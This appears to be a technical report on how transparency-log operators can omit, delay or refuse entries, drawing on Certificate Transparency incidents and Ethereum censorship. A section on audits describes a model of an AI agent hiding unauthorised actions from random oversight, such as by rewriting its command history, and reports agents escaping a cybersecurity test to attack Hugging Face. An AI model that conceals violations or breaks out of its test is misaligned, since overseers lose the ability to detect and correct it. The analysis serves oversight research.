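One remedy is to write acceptance rules that a computer can apply. The SCITT interface partly supports this. Birkholz and colleagues want the outcome of a registration to depend only on authenticated inputs, or on inputs that the operator has recorded in the log, so that auditors can replay the decision. A refused submitter could run the same rule on its own record and show that the rule accepts it.

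Checking a record against the log's published acceptance rule would show that the record qualified, but not that the operator received it. The check also works only if everyone can obtain the information the rule depends on. Anyone with the certificate can read its expiry date, for example, but only the operator knows the load on its server at a given moment. A precise rule may still be unfair, for instance by excluding a company by name, but the unfairness is then public and relying parties can decide whether to accept the log.

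The operator could also sign its refusals. A useful signed refusal would contain the hash of the submission, the time, the policy version and the rule that the submission broke. If the operator signs a statement that it refused a record because the issuer was not on its list, but the signed list in the log includes that issuer, the two signed statements contradict each other. The omission then becomes a commission fault that anyone can verify. Chrome's ban on signing promises for rejected submissions would not prohibit this, because a refusal is not a promise.

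A dishonest operator will not sign a refusal if it can stay silent, because a signed false reason is evidence that can be held against it for years. If it must give a reason, it can sign "server overloaded", which no outsider can refute. Signed refusals are therefore most useful for catching honest operators' mistakes and settling disputes over how to read a rule. Against a dishonest operator, they need a further rule that penalises silence, and enforcing that rule requires someone to show that the entry was submitted.

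### Relays and public queues

An independent relay can provide that evidence. It would work much like the witnesses in *PeerReview*:

1. The submitter gives the record to the relay, which signs a dated receipt for it.
2. The relay sends the record to the operator and keeps trying for a set period.
3. If the operator answers, the relay passes the answer on to the submitter.
4. If not, the relay publishes a signed report with the hash of the record and the times of its attempts.

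The fair exchange problem also arises between the submitter and the relay, because the relay can take the record and sign nothing. A submitter therefore needs several relays to choose from. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly assume that every faulty computer has at least one honest witness. Relays also bring risks. They see the record before it is public, and one of them might warn whoever wants it kept out. The operator might block a relay on the grounds that it sends too much traffic. A submitter that wanted to discredit an operator could also set up its own relays and have them report attempts they never made.

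A public queue goes further by making the operator responsible for collecting submissions, so the operator could no longer say that a record had not arrived. Submitters would post their records on a public list, and the operator would have to include each one or sign a refusal by a deadline. The closest thing in *PeerReview* is the collection of unanswered challenges that each computer's witnesses keep, which any other computer can fetch.

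Whoever runs the queue could leave a submission out of it, so the queue needs safeguards against omission just as the log does. The queue would also attract junk, and every submission would become public before the operator decided whether to accept it. Submitters with confidential records could post only a hash, but then the operator could again claim that nobody had sent it the text. The queue would also have to keep old items. In *PeerReview*, computers eventually delete old log entries, after which a suspect that no one has exposed may become trusted again, though Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for months.

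### Three relays and one ignored submission

Suppose the software company uses three relays run by separate organisations. On Monday at 10:00, each relay signs a receipt for the same record. Each sends the record to the operator at 10:01 and again every hour until 10:01 on Tuesday, which makes 25 attempts per relay, and none gets an answer. All three publish signed reports. During the same 24 hours, the operator signs tree heads that cover 200,000 new entries, and the company's record is not among them.

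The reports are good evidence that the record existed on Monday and that the company handed it over. All three relays would have to lie to fake this evidence. In general, if up to f relays may be dishonest, f + 1 matching reports guarantee that at least one is true. Anyone who believes that at least one relay is honest can therefore reject the explanation that the company never sent the record.

Independent random losses are not a plausible explanation either. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of all three relays failing in the same hour would be one in a million, and 25 such hours in a row would be practically impossible. But network failures are often not independent. The relays may rent servers from the same provider, whose link to the operator is down, or the operator's firewall may have blocked all three because of something one of them did. The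 200,000 new entries show that the log was working, but the relays may still have been unable to reach it.

The reports do not prove that the operator saw the record. Error codes instead of silence would not necessarily have proved it either, because caches, gateways and other equipment between the two sides can generate such codes, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. The reports also do not show that the record met the log's criteria. The relays could check this themselves and add the result if the criteria are precise enough for a computer to apply, but not if they include the stability of the service.

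An outsider who trusts none of the relays cannot tell whether something went wrong on the operator's side or on the way to it, or whether the company and three relays are conspiring against the operator. A report from a fourth relay would make a conspiracy less likely, but it would not include the operator's signature.

The operator's simplest response is to accept the record on Tuesday at 11:00. The suspicion then lapses, as it would in *PeerReview*, and nobody has proved a fault. The difference between the relays' receipts and the time in the log entry still shows a delay of 25 hours. This delay may be harmless for a record that people will consult for years. But if the record was a warning about a defective software update, the operator may have wanted only to delay it.

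If the log's rules instead required the operator to answer anything sent through a recognised relay within one hour, and treated silence as a breach whatever the reason, the three reports would establish a breach for everyone who trusts at least one of the relays. They would not establish that the operator meant to keep this record out, because an honest operator with a misconfigured firewall would also be in breach. Whoever enforces the rule would have to excuse some breaches of this kind, and an operator could suppress a single record by having one deliberate breach excused as a fault.

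## What happened when real logs missed their deadlines?

Operators have repeatedly missed the maximum merge delay (MMD), the time limit for adding a promised entry to the log. They have usually blamed overloaded databases, and the public evidence mostly fits that explanation. An operator that wanted to delay one particular entry could give the same excuse.

### Google's Aviator, 2016

Aviator was one of Google's oldest logs. Google normally added new entries to it within about an hour and a half, well inside its MMD of 24 hours. Over three days in October 2016 the delay rose to 26.2 hours, as Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, told Chrome's policy mailing list. Google added entries in batches and signed a tree head for each batch. Five batches in a row contained late entries:

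| Batch | Entries added | Late entries | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,500 | 9,205 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 26,250 | 26,250 | 100% |
| 3 | 19,500 | 19,500 | 100% |
| 4 | 102,500 | 99,291 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 171,000 | 28,302 | 16.6% |

About 182,500 entries were late. A few high-volume clients had submitted certificates faster than Google could add them, and Google's protection against flooding did not start when it should have. Ben Laurie confirmed that the clients were backfilling, or copying existing certificates into the log in bulk. To reduce the backlog, Google, without announcing it, rejected precertificates for an hour and finished certificates for four and three-quarter hours.

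Chrome then had to decide whether to penalize a log run by Google. Gervase Markham of Mozilla wanted it removed because Chrome had removed other operators' logs and he thought Google should hold itself to the highest standard. Brian Smith, another participant, argued that the 24-hour limit already allowed time for major breakdowns. Tom Ritter would have forgiven an operator that caught up half a day late, but not one whose software dropped entries until somebody happened to notice.

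Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* (2016) that a single missed deadline did not justify disqualification, but that Google's log team had agreed to close Aviator anyway to answer the suspicion of favouritism. According to Sleevi's *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (2016), Google would stop accepting new entries on 1 December 2016 and publish a final tree head, and browsers would continue to count the promises the log had already signed. Anyone could then check an old promise against a list that would no longer grow, and Chrome would disqualify the log at once if a promised certificate was missing from it.

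### Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1

Sectigo is a CA that also runs logs. Its Sabre 2025h1 log was for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025, so certificates valid for 90 days began to qualify on 3 October 2024. About two weeks later, the backlog got out of control. On 21 October, Ayer (2024) reported in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* that an entry was still missing from the tree almost 28 hours after its timestamp. His monitor had detected the problem 18 hours earlier, when the delay was about 26 hours.

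Chrome had also seen the problem, through its audits of promises and its regular checks, but Rob Stradling of Sectigo said the company first learned of it from Ayer's email. Sectigo's software was recording the relevant measurements but had no effective alarm for them. About an hour after the email, Sectigo blocked all submissions, and it kept them blocked for almost 39 hours while the log caught up. Stradling identified the database as the bottleneck. By the end of October the delay was back up to about 13.5 hours.

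On 2 February 2025, Chrome began to receive many errors from the log. DeBlasio (2025) wrote in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* that Chrome had collected several hundred late certificates, some from its own test submissions and some from ordinary websites. Sectigo blocked submissions again, for nearly two days. On 26 March, the log exceeded its limit again, for just over 28 hours. This time Sectigo's own monitoring detected the violation, and Chrome also sent a notification.

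Sectigo planned to move to new logs with a faster database. Until then, it might tighten its limits on submissions. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo was "not particularly fond" of stricter limits, but he thought them "the lesser of two evils" compared with another missed deadline.

### Promises that operators never kept

Sabre added entries late, but the log run by StartCom, another CA, lost some altogether. In December 2017 Google compared promises found in use with the contents of StartCom's log. Sleevi (2017) reported in *StartCom Log misbehaving* that some certificates had never entered the tree and others had entered it far too late. Ayer then audited every promise embedded in a certificate in the public logs and found 85 that StartCom had not kept. Cloudflare had submitted 2,170 certificates over almost three weeks and found 2 missing. StartCom stopped accepting entries within a day or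 so and promised an incident report, but on 22 December it was still investigating.

Sleevi called the late additions troubling because StartCom had neither reported nor explained them. Of the incidents here, this one came closest to raising suspicion that the omission was deliberate. But the 85 certificates were all in other public logs, which is how Ayer found them, so leaving them out of StartCom's log did not hide them. His method could not have found a certificate that was missing from every log.

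DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log lost entries in March 2025. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) reports that engineers found entries in the log's database that had not reached the tree after several days. The database had about half the disk capacity it needed. Alarms had gone off, but nobody acted on them until 31 March, partly because the staff who received them did not know the logging software. Two other DigiCert logs, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, missed their deadlines in the same month. Someone had been submitting finished certificates in bulk to DigiCert's newer logs, and DigiCert had set no rate limit. Chrome's audits of promises produced regular reports about both logs. DigiCert retired all three logs.

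The TrustAsia delays of July 2025 had a similar cause. In the May 2026 dispute over entry times, Ayer did not accuse the operator of hiding anything. No one presented evidence in any of these incidents that an operator had omitted or delayed an entry on purpose. That is only weak evidence that no operator ever has, because Chrome's random audits would probably miss a single hidden certificate.

### How a deadline encourages refusal

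An overloaded operator refuses submissions because it can't add them in time. Suppose it promises to add each entry within 24 hours and can add 100 entries a second, or 8.64 million in 24 hours. Once 8.64 million entries are waiting, any further entry will be late. If submissions keep arriving at 150 a second, the operator can either sign promises it will break or turn some submitters away. Smith proposed in 2016 that an operator should make this estimate for each submission and sign a promise only if it expected to keep it.

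Laurie objected that the rules at the time made compliance impossible, because they counted both including entries late and refusing submissions as violations. Sleevi replied that an operator could limit submissions and treat the interruption as downtime, as long as it stayed above 99% availability. Google's policy has since become more explicit, and encourages operators to put including entries on time and keeping them available ahead of accepting new ones. Matt Palmer quoted that passage in the discussion *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025).

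This order of priorities makes sense for certificates. In the discussion Hadfield opened, Ayer pointed out that a delay exposes users, whereas a refusal protects them because browsers reject certificates without promises. But if people act on a record whether or not a log contains it, refusing the record leaves them with neither a promise nor an entry.

When logs refuse certificates, some submitters are affected more than others. Only a CA can submit a precertificate, but anyone can submit a finished certificate, including a researcher who has found a suspicious one. Google blocked finished certificates on Aviator for almost five times as long as precertificates, and in 2025 DigiCert planned a rate limit aimed at finished certificates. In 2016, Ayer suggested that an overloaded operator should serve trusted CAs first. Smith disagreed, arguing that logs exist to keep CAs in check and that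 a few busy CAs could then crowd out everyone else.

Smith proposed instead that an overloaded operator store the submission and log it when it could, without signing a promise. The operator would then have no promise to break, but Ayer noted that no one could check whether it had done what it said it would.

The pressure to add entries on time can also lead an operator to block downloads. On 29 April 2025, DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log fell behind, mostly because monitors were downloading so many entries. Rick Roos of DigiCert explained that the backlog cleared when engineers switched off downloads and grew when they switched them on again. DigiCert paused downloads for a time, withholding entries so that it could add others on time, and kept submissions off for most of the next three days.

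### Telling an overload from a selective delay

The proof of a late entry is the same whatever caused the delay, so an outsider can learn about the cause only by comparing that entry with others.

Aviator's index numbers show the pattern expected from an overload. In every batch that was only partly late, the late entries came first, in one unbroken block. An overlong queue produces this pattern because the certificates that have waited longest go in first, whoever issued them. If Google had been delaying chosen certificates, outsiders would have expected a few late entries scattered among punctual ones.

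| Compare late entries by | An overload | A selective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Everyone who submitted in the same period waits | One submitter waits while others do not |
| Subject | The websites have nothing in common | The same website or kind of record keeps being late |
| Time | The delay builds up and clears over hours or days | The delay affects single entries at otherwise quiet times |

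Late entries are hard to compare by submitter because a log entry shows which CA issued the certificate, but only the operator's server records show who submitted it. Outsiders can group late entries by CA instead, if they compare certificates accepted at about the same time. Otherwise it will look as if the operator discriminates against a CA that submits in large bursts, because its own bursts fill the queue.

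Suppose an operator accepts 200 certificates in one minute, 10 of them from the same CA, and adds only those 10 late. If every set of 10 were equally likely to be late, the chance of it being this set would be about 1 in 2.2 × 10¹⁶. That rules out random delays, but a systematic fault could have the same result. For example, one server may have handled all of that CA's submissions and then lost its connection to the database. The operator could produce records of the fault, but outsiders would have to take them on trust unless other submitters had the same trouble with that server.

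In 2016, Laurie suggested a similar comparison for refusals, in which a submitter who gets no answer can check whether the operator was adding other people's new certificates at the time.

None of these comparisons works with a single certificate. If an operator adds one entry in 200 late, each late entry will belong to some website, and a delay affecting a bank doesn't prove the delay was deliberate. Someone who checks thousands of site owners for suspicious delays will also find a few striking coincidences. Repeated delays are better evidence, such as late certificates for the same bank in three separate quiet weeks.

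Chrome's test submissions can also help show whether a delay was targeted. The late certificates from Sabre in February 2025 included Google's own tests, which an operator picking targets could have recognised and added on time. Their lateness therefore points to a general fault, but it does not rule out an operator using the fault to hide one further, deliberate delay. During Aviator's second and third batches, every entry was late, so a deliberate delay would not have stood out.

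### Removal from the list

The main penalty for a log operator is removal from the browsers' lists of accepted logs. Under Google's policy, Chrome may remove a log at any time and for any reason. Acer describes how, in practice, the Chrome team investigates, often discusses the case in public, and checks what a removal would break. In *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that the policy now also covers how the team judges an incident's severity.

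Chrome can remove a log without breaking the websites that depend on it. When DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log developed errors that could not be repaired, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that Chrome would not count promises the log signed after 24 July 2025. Earlier promises embedded in certificates still counted as long as each certificate also had one from a log that Chrome had not retired, so most site owners did not have to do anything.

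Removal is also a moderate penalty for the operator. Chrome has let operators apply again with a new log, and Sleevi told StartCom that it was welcome to do so. DeBlasio estimated that checking and introducing a replacement takes around 100 days. But Ritter warned in 2016 that an organisation whose log is removed is being told that its investment was not good enough, which may discourage others from running logs at all. Let's Encrypt (2025) argues that removal also disrupts the operator and its users and leaves everyone with fewer logs.

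Chrome has reasons to hesitate before closing a log. Smith warned during the Aviator debate that a log could become "too big to fail". In April 2025, Chrome agreed that Yeti 2025 should close soon, but closing it immediately would have left DigiCert with no log for certificates expiring before July.

Logs can also be removed when their operators have done nothing wrong. In 2021 a single bit changed in a stored hash in DigiCert's Yeti2022 log, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, which made part of the log impossible to verify. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021) stressed that nothing pointed to a fault by DigiCert, but Chrome still had to retire the log.

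### When omission pays

Let G be what an operator gains by omitting an entry, d the probability that someone detects the omission and the operator pays for it, and L the resulting loss. If the operator cares only about the average outcome, omission pays when

G > d × L

The penalty deters the operator only if the loss, L, is larger than G/d, the gain divided by the probability of detection. If that probability is 1%, the loss must exceed 100 times the gain. An operator offered $10,000 to hide a certificate would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than $1 million.

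Chrome's sampling of 1 in 10,000 new exposures gives a range of values for d, if every audit that finds the omission leads to removal:

| Browsers that receive the false certificate | Detection probability | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 times the gain |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 times the gain |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about 11 times the gain |
| 6,931 | 50% | twice the gain |

The penalty is weakest against an attack on a few people, and the real figures are worse than these. If Chrome accepted overload as an excuse in half of all cases, the loss would have to be twice as large. Accidents also weaken the penalty. Suppose an honest operator has a 20% chance of losing its log to a fault anyway. An omission then leads to the loss of a log the operator would otherwise have kept only in the other 80% of cases, so at 1% detection the loss must exceed 125 times the gain.

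The loss also shrinks as a log gets older. By June 2025, a log for certificates expiring in the first half of that year had almost no useful life left, so its operator would have lost very little if it were removed. The operator's other logs and its reputation are worth more than such a log. A CA that runs logs, such as DigiCert or Sectigo, would also put its certificate business at risk if collusion were proven. Nobody has published figures for the gains or losses, so the calculation shows how large a penalty would have to be, but not whether the existing one is large enough.

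### Concealment in response to audits

The calculation treats d as fixed, but someone who expects an audit may work harder to hide. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this response in an economic model of an AI agent, not a log operator. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorised one, for instance by rewriting its command history. The company that provides the agent audits at random and sets the penalty.

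In an invented example, a violation is worth 10 to the agent and the penalty is 100. An audit always finds an unconcealed violation, but the agent can give up 3 to conceal it, which lowers the chance that an audit finds it to one in five.

| Audit rate | Average result of violating openly | Average result of concealing | What the agent does | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 6.4 | Violates openly | 3% |
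| 5% | 5 | 6 | Violates and conceals | 1% |
| 40% | −30 | −1 | Obeys | – |

When the audit rate rises from 3% to 5%, the chance of catching this agent falls from 3% to 1%. But the extra audits deter some other agents. An agent with only 3.5 to gain would violate openly at 3%, but at 5% it would lose on average whether or not it concealed the violation, so it obeys. Gans and Holden prove that, in general, stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that still violate conceal more, and audits can catch a smaller share of them.

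They also find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary. In the example, a 5% audit rate would be enough if the penalty were above 700. But if the agent could erase all the evidence at a cost of 3, it would gain 7 from every violation, whatever the audit rate or penalty.

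Gans and Holden apply the model to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The worst outcome the agents expected was losing credit for a task. Many of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt could not leave an agent worse off.

Log operators differ from these agents in ways that affect how far the result applies to them. OpenAI writes its agents' objective and can make a penalty as large as it likes, whereas Chrome can do little more than remove logs. An operator whose log is about to close is like an agent with no credit left to lose. Operators can also predict some audits, such as Google's test submissions. However, they cannot erase a promise once it is in someone else's certificate, so a larger penalty could still deter them from breaking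 one. An operator that refuses a submission signs nothing, which leaves no evidence for imposing a penalty, however large.

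## Do several logs, or rules that force inclusion, stop selective refusal?

If one operator ignores a record, the submitter can send it to another that will accept it, without having to prove that the first ignored it. Adding logs can therefore make refusal less effective, but it also gives an attacker who wants browsers to accept an unpublished certificate more operators to choose from.

### How many operators have to be honest

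Treitz and Künnemann count seven operators whose logs Chrome trusts, seven for Firefox and eight for Safari. Because each browser wants promises from two different operators, an attacker with a false certificate needs two that will collude. Eight operators form 28 possible pairs, and the attacker needs only one of them. The attack is ruled out only if no more than one operator would collude. With N trusted operators and n required promises, the number that must be honest is

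N − (n − 1)

This gives 7 of 8 for Safari and 6 of 7 for Chrome and Firefox. The browsers' lists are almost the same, so a pair that can deceive the users of one browser can usually deceive the users of the others.

If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being willing to collude, the chance that a list includes at least two willing operators is 1.4% with four operators, 5.7% with eight and 18.9% with sixteen.

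A submitter who only wants to publish a record, such as a researcher who has found a suspicious certificate, needs one willing log, so every additional operator helps. A CA that wants browsers to accept its certificate needs as many willing operators as the browser requires promises. With eight operators, the figures are:

| Promises required, each from a different operator | Colluding operators needed to hide a certificate | Refusing operators needed to block one |
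|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

Requiring more promises makes a certificate harder to hide but also easier to block. Requiring two seems a reasonable compromise for certificates, because seven operators would have to refuse a CA before it could no longer get two promises.

If each record is published in only one of eight logs, a monitor has to read all eight to see every record. A record in a log that nobody reads will go unnoticed even though it is public.

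### When logs refuse together

Suppose that a company can submit a record to four logs, and that each refuses with probability 0.2. If the refusals are independent, all four refuse with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about once in 625 records. Now suppose that 5% of the time something makes all four refuse at once. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052

or about 5.2%. Six more logs exposed to the same cause would bring this down only to 5.0%.

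Checking the logs one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each log would refuse 24% of submissions overall, and multiplying the four rates would give a 0.33% chance that all four refuse the same submission, less than a fifteenth of the true figure.

A court order could make every log operator in one country refuse the same record. A large customer that pays for several logs could do the same by threatening to leave them all, and a company that owns several logs under different names could refuse the record in each. Operators may also refuse the same record without outside pressure because they follow the same acceptance rule. For example, Chrome lets all logs reject expired certificates, so a researcher who finds an old false certificate may have nowhere to submit it. Adding one log in another country, with a different owner and different rules, would therefore help the submitter more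 than adding ten that resemble the existing logs.

The 5% in this example is invented. The best measurements of a real case come from Ethereum, where many independent parties had the same reason to refuse.

### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public append-only record of payments and other transactions that many computers maintain jointly. In each 12-second slot, one of these computers, called validators, proposes a block of new transactions. Most proposers take their block from a specialised builder, usually through an intermediary called a relay. A transaction that one proposer leaves out can go into the next block, so its sender in effect gets a new log operator each slot.

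Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hide who paid whom. Criminals used it too, including a North Korean group that had stolen more than $600 million in cryptocurrency. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited US persons from dealing with it. Many builders and relays then began leaving out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses.

Two months later, Haig reported in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* that over half of all blocks appeared to exclude these wallets. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) covered only blocks from specialised builders. At first, more than 80% of these came through relays that described themselves as complying with the sanctions. That figure overstates how much was blocked, because all of those relays let some sanctioned transactions through. Sanctioned transactions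 appeared in 0.21% of blocks from Flashbots, then the largest relay, and in more than 14% of blocks from a relay called Manifold.

Relays also applied the rule unevenly over time. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of ways to limit the power of those who order transactions, reports that Flashbots complied with OFAC sanctions until 8 November 2022, when OFAC added an address to its list. Flashbots then began accepting transactions that involved newly listed addresses.

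The sanctioned transactions were late but still included, because some proposers and relays never excluded them. If a share c of slots excludes a transaction, and the slots are independent, the average extra wait is 12 × c/(1 − c) seconds.

| Share of slots that exclude the transaction | Average extra wait | Time by which 99% of such transactions are in |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 4 seconds | 48 seconds |
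| 50% | 12 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 80% | 48 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 minutes | about 1.5 hours |
| 100% | no limit | never |

The measured delays were of similar magnitude to those in the upper rows. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* found a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. Fees could explain part of such a gap, since builders prefer transactions that pay more. *Estimating inclusion delays for censored transactions* therefore compared each sanctioned transaction with others in the same block that paid a fee within 10% of its own. On 1 February 2023, sanctioned transactions waited a median of 23.02 seconds, but they numbered only 133 among more than a million transactions.

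The scenario in the last row of the table was a real possibility. Validators vote on each block, and a block without enough votes drops out of the chain. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the Ethereum company Gnosis, warned in October 2022 that if the censoring validators stopped voting for other people's blocks, their own blocks would eventually form the official chain. Sanctioned transactions would then have been shut out completely. They are only delayed when a majority leaves them out of its own blocks but still accepts other people's.

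Having many operators can also help less when each takes a long turn. L2BEAT, a site that tracks networks built around Ethereum, lists 104 validators for Polygon PoS, but one chosen producer makes 6,400 blocks in a row. At two seconds a block, that producer can keep a transaction out for more than three and a half hours.

### Who kept including the transactions

*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, February 2025) summarises research by Jon Durfee and Michael Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the ten largest proposers, with data to December 2023. Some of the ten included no Tornado Cash transactions in a given month, while others approved more than 700 blocks containing them. The two largest, which together accounted for about 40% of all blocks, kept approving such blocks throughout.

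Durfee and Lee doubt that money was the reason, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees than other blocks. They conclude that the large proposers valued an open system. The fee gap fits this explanation but does not show whether a proposer had a better offer for the same slot.

From August 2023, a single builder, Titan, built nearly all the Tornado Cash blocks of those two proposers. Although Ethereum has a great many validators, the inclusion of these transactions had come to depend largely on two proposers and one builder. If Titan had changed its policy, as other builders had done when the legal position changed, much of the remaining access could have disappeared at once.

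The share of Ethereum blocks that complied with the sanctions later fell to about a quarter, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025. It found that use collapsed after the sanctions, with the pools for large sums emptying first, and that people did not come back after OFAC lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

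The sanctions drove away most of the people who would have submitted a transaction, but the waiting times don't reflect this because they cover only submitted transactions. A median delay of a few seconds therefore greatly understates the harm.

### Going around the operator

Some systems built on Ethereum have only one operator, so users whose transactions are refused cannot wait for another operator to include them. A rollup is a network that processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum. Its sequencer decides which transactions to process and in what order. *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) explains that a sequencer can exclude particular users or types of transaction.

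Many rollups therefore have a second entrance, a program on Ethereum that some of them call a delayed inbox. In its strongest form it works like this:

1. The user sends the transaction to the inbox and pays Ethereum's fee.
2. The inbox adds it to a queue that everyone can read, and Ethereum records the time.
3. The sequencer has a fixed period in which to process it as usual.
4. If the sequencer does nothing, the user can have the inbox add the transaction to the rollup's official list.
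5. Anyone who works out the rollup's balances has to count the transaction, because the rules define the official list as the one on Ethereum.

Suppose the waiting period is 12 hours. A transaction that enters the queue on Monday at 10:00 can then go into the official list at 22:00 that day. As with a public queue for log submissions, the user does not have to show that the sequencer received the transaction. It can go in without the sequencer's help whether the sequencer broke down or deliberately refused it.

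*A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (2025) reports a classification from December 2024 in which 12.5% of rollups gave users no way to force a transaction in. Others had a queue that the sequencer had to process in order, but users could not process it themselves if the sequencer stopped. Even this weaker arrangement prevents the sequencer from quietly singling out one user, because keeping out one queued transaction also holds up everything behind it.

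A queue can also have rules about what may enter it. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes a model in which a new blacklist must join the same queue as the transactions. The rollup must process everything ahead of the blacklist under the old rules, and anything that breaks the new rules can no longer join. This stops an operator from holding a submission back until it has tightened its policy, which the supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues allows. The queue does not protect anyone who is on the blacklist from the start.

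Forced inclusion works only if the transaction first gets into Ethereum. If Ethereum's own builders exclude the message to the inbox, the waiting period never begins.

### Lists that the builder must honour

Ethereum's developers have designed a rule against that kind of exclusion, called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL. Its formal name is EIP-7805. *Hegotá*, the Ethereum project's page about the upgrade that was to contain it, describes the aim as spreading the choice of transactions across many validators. In each slot:

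1. A committee of validators watches the public pool of waiting transactions. The committee has 16 members in Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec*, the plan for a first test network.
2. Each member publishes a list of transactions that ought to go into the block.
3. The builder combines the lists. It may add other transactions and still decides the order.
4. The builder must include every valid transaction on the lists as long as the block has room.
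5. The validators who vote on the block compare it with the lists they have received. They do not vote for a block that breaks the rule, so it drops out of the chain.

One willing committee member is enough to get a transaction listed. If 80% of validators would leave it out, and the committee is a random sample, the chance that all 16 members leave it out is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%. Without FOCIL, if 80% of builders and proposers excluded the transaction, it would be missing from 80% of blocks. The calculation assumes that members decide independently. If 95% of validators obey the same court order, the transaction is left off every list in 44% of slots.

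Because of the exception for full blocks, a builder can leave out listed transactions by filling the block with others. *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025) therefore also analyses a stricter version, in which listed transactions must be included even if the block is full. Another version allows each committee member to list only one transaction per sender.

A rich opponent could also pay the committee. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) works out the price of keeping one transaction out. If the committee has κ members, each takes a bribe of ε, arranging each bribe costs c, and C is what it would cost to bribe the builder without FOCIL, the cost per slot is

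κ × (ε + c) + C

With a 16-member committee, FOCIL adds 16 small bribes to the existing cost of keeping a transaction out. Each bribe, ε, can be small because a member who leaves a transaction off a list breaks no rule and has little to lose. The briber has to pay again in every slot, but later committees don't have to make up for an omission, so a briber who keeps paying can keep the transaction out for good.

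Forced inclusion may also slow a system down. *The latency cost of censorship resistance*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, reports a proof that guaranteeing inclusion takes at least five rounds of messages in the best case, compared with three for ordinary agreement between computers. It argues that the extra delay is worthwhile because suppressing a transaction for even one block delays it more than the extra rounds do.

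### FOCIL in late 2026

Ethereum has not adopted FOCIL, and in December 2026 its developers put it off again. Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) reported in January that they had moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep that upgrade small. By April they had chosen it as a main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá, according to Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 9* (2026). The foundation planned to start the first test network on 31 August. In September, The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) still listed censorship resistance among the proposals for Hegotá, which the project expected to launch in the second quarter of 2027.

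On 3 December the developers agreed to drop FOCIL from the Hegotá fork. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), summarising a report by the news site Unchained, says that FOCIL's champions, Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song, led the withdrawal. All six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported the withdrawal. They thought the design was too complex and not ready, and they wanted to focus on signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The decision still needed formal approval the following week.

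Nobody yet knows how FOCIL would perform on the live network against people with a reason to evade it. The delayed inbox is better tested, and it is simpler because it needs no committee.

### What a log of agent records could borrow

The operator of a log for AI agents' records could accept a similar duty. Several independent organisations would collect records and publish lists of them, and the operator would have to include every listed record. Witnesses, who already countersign tree heads, would refuse to sign if the log left out a listed record. To check this, they would need the lists and inclusion proofs as well as the single tree head they store now. For 1,000 listed records in a log of 100 million entries, the proofs would total a little under a megabyte, which is manageable.

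The rule would work only if somebody rejected tree heads that lacked countersignatures. On Ethereum, a builder whose block drops out of the chain loses its income from that block, but the operator of an agent log might lose nothing if its customers kept using the log.

Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, which pays for the work and discourages junk. If a log charged one cent per record, a company whose agents produced a million records a day would pay $10,000 a day. The company could instead hash each day's records together and submit only the final hash for one cent, but a forced-inclusion rule would then guarantee inclusion only of the hash, not of any particular record under it. It would be better to keep ordinary submission free and charge only for forced inclusion, as rollups in effect do. Few people would need forced inclusion, but even a small fee, or the trouble of paying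 it, might deter an individual who wants to report what someone else's agent did.

A log that charges no fee and must accept every entry is easy to flood. Letting the operator refuse entries when the log is full would be easier to abuse than FOCIL's exception for full blocks, because an Ethereum builder has to pay for much of the filler, while the operator of a free log can fill it with junk at almost no cost. A limit per sender would help only if senders could not create new identities at will.

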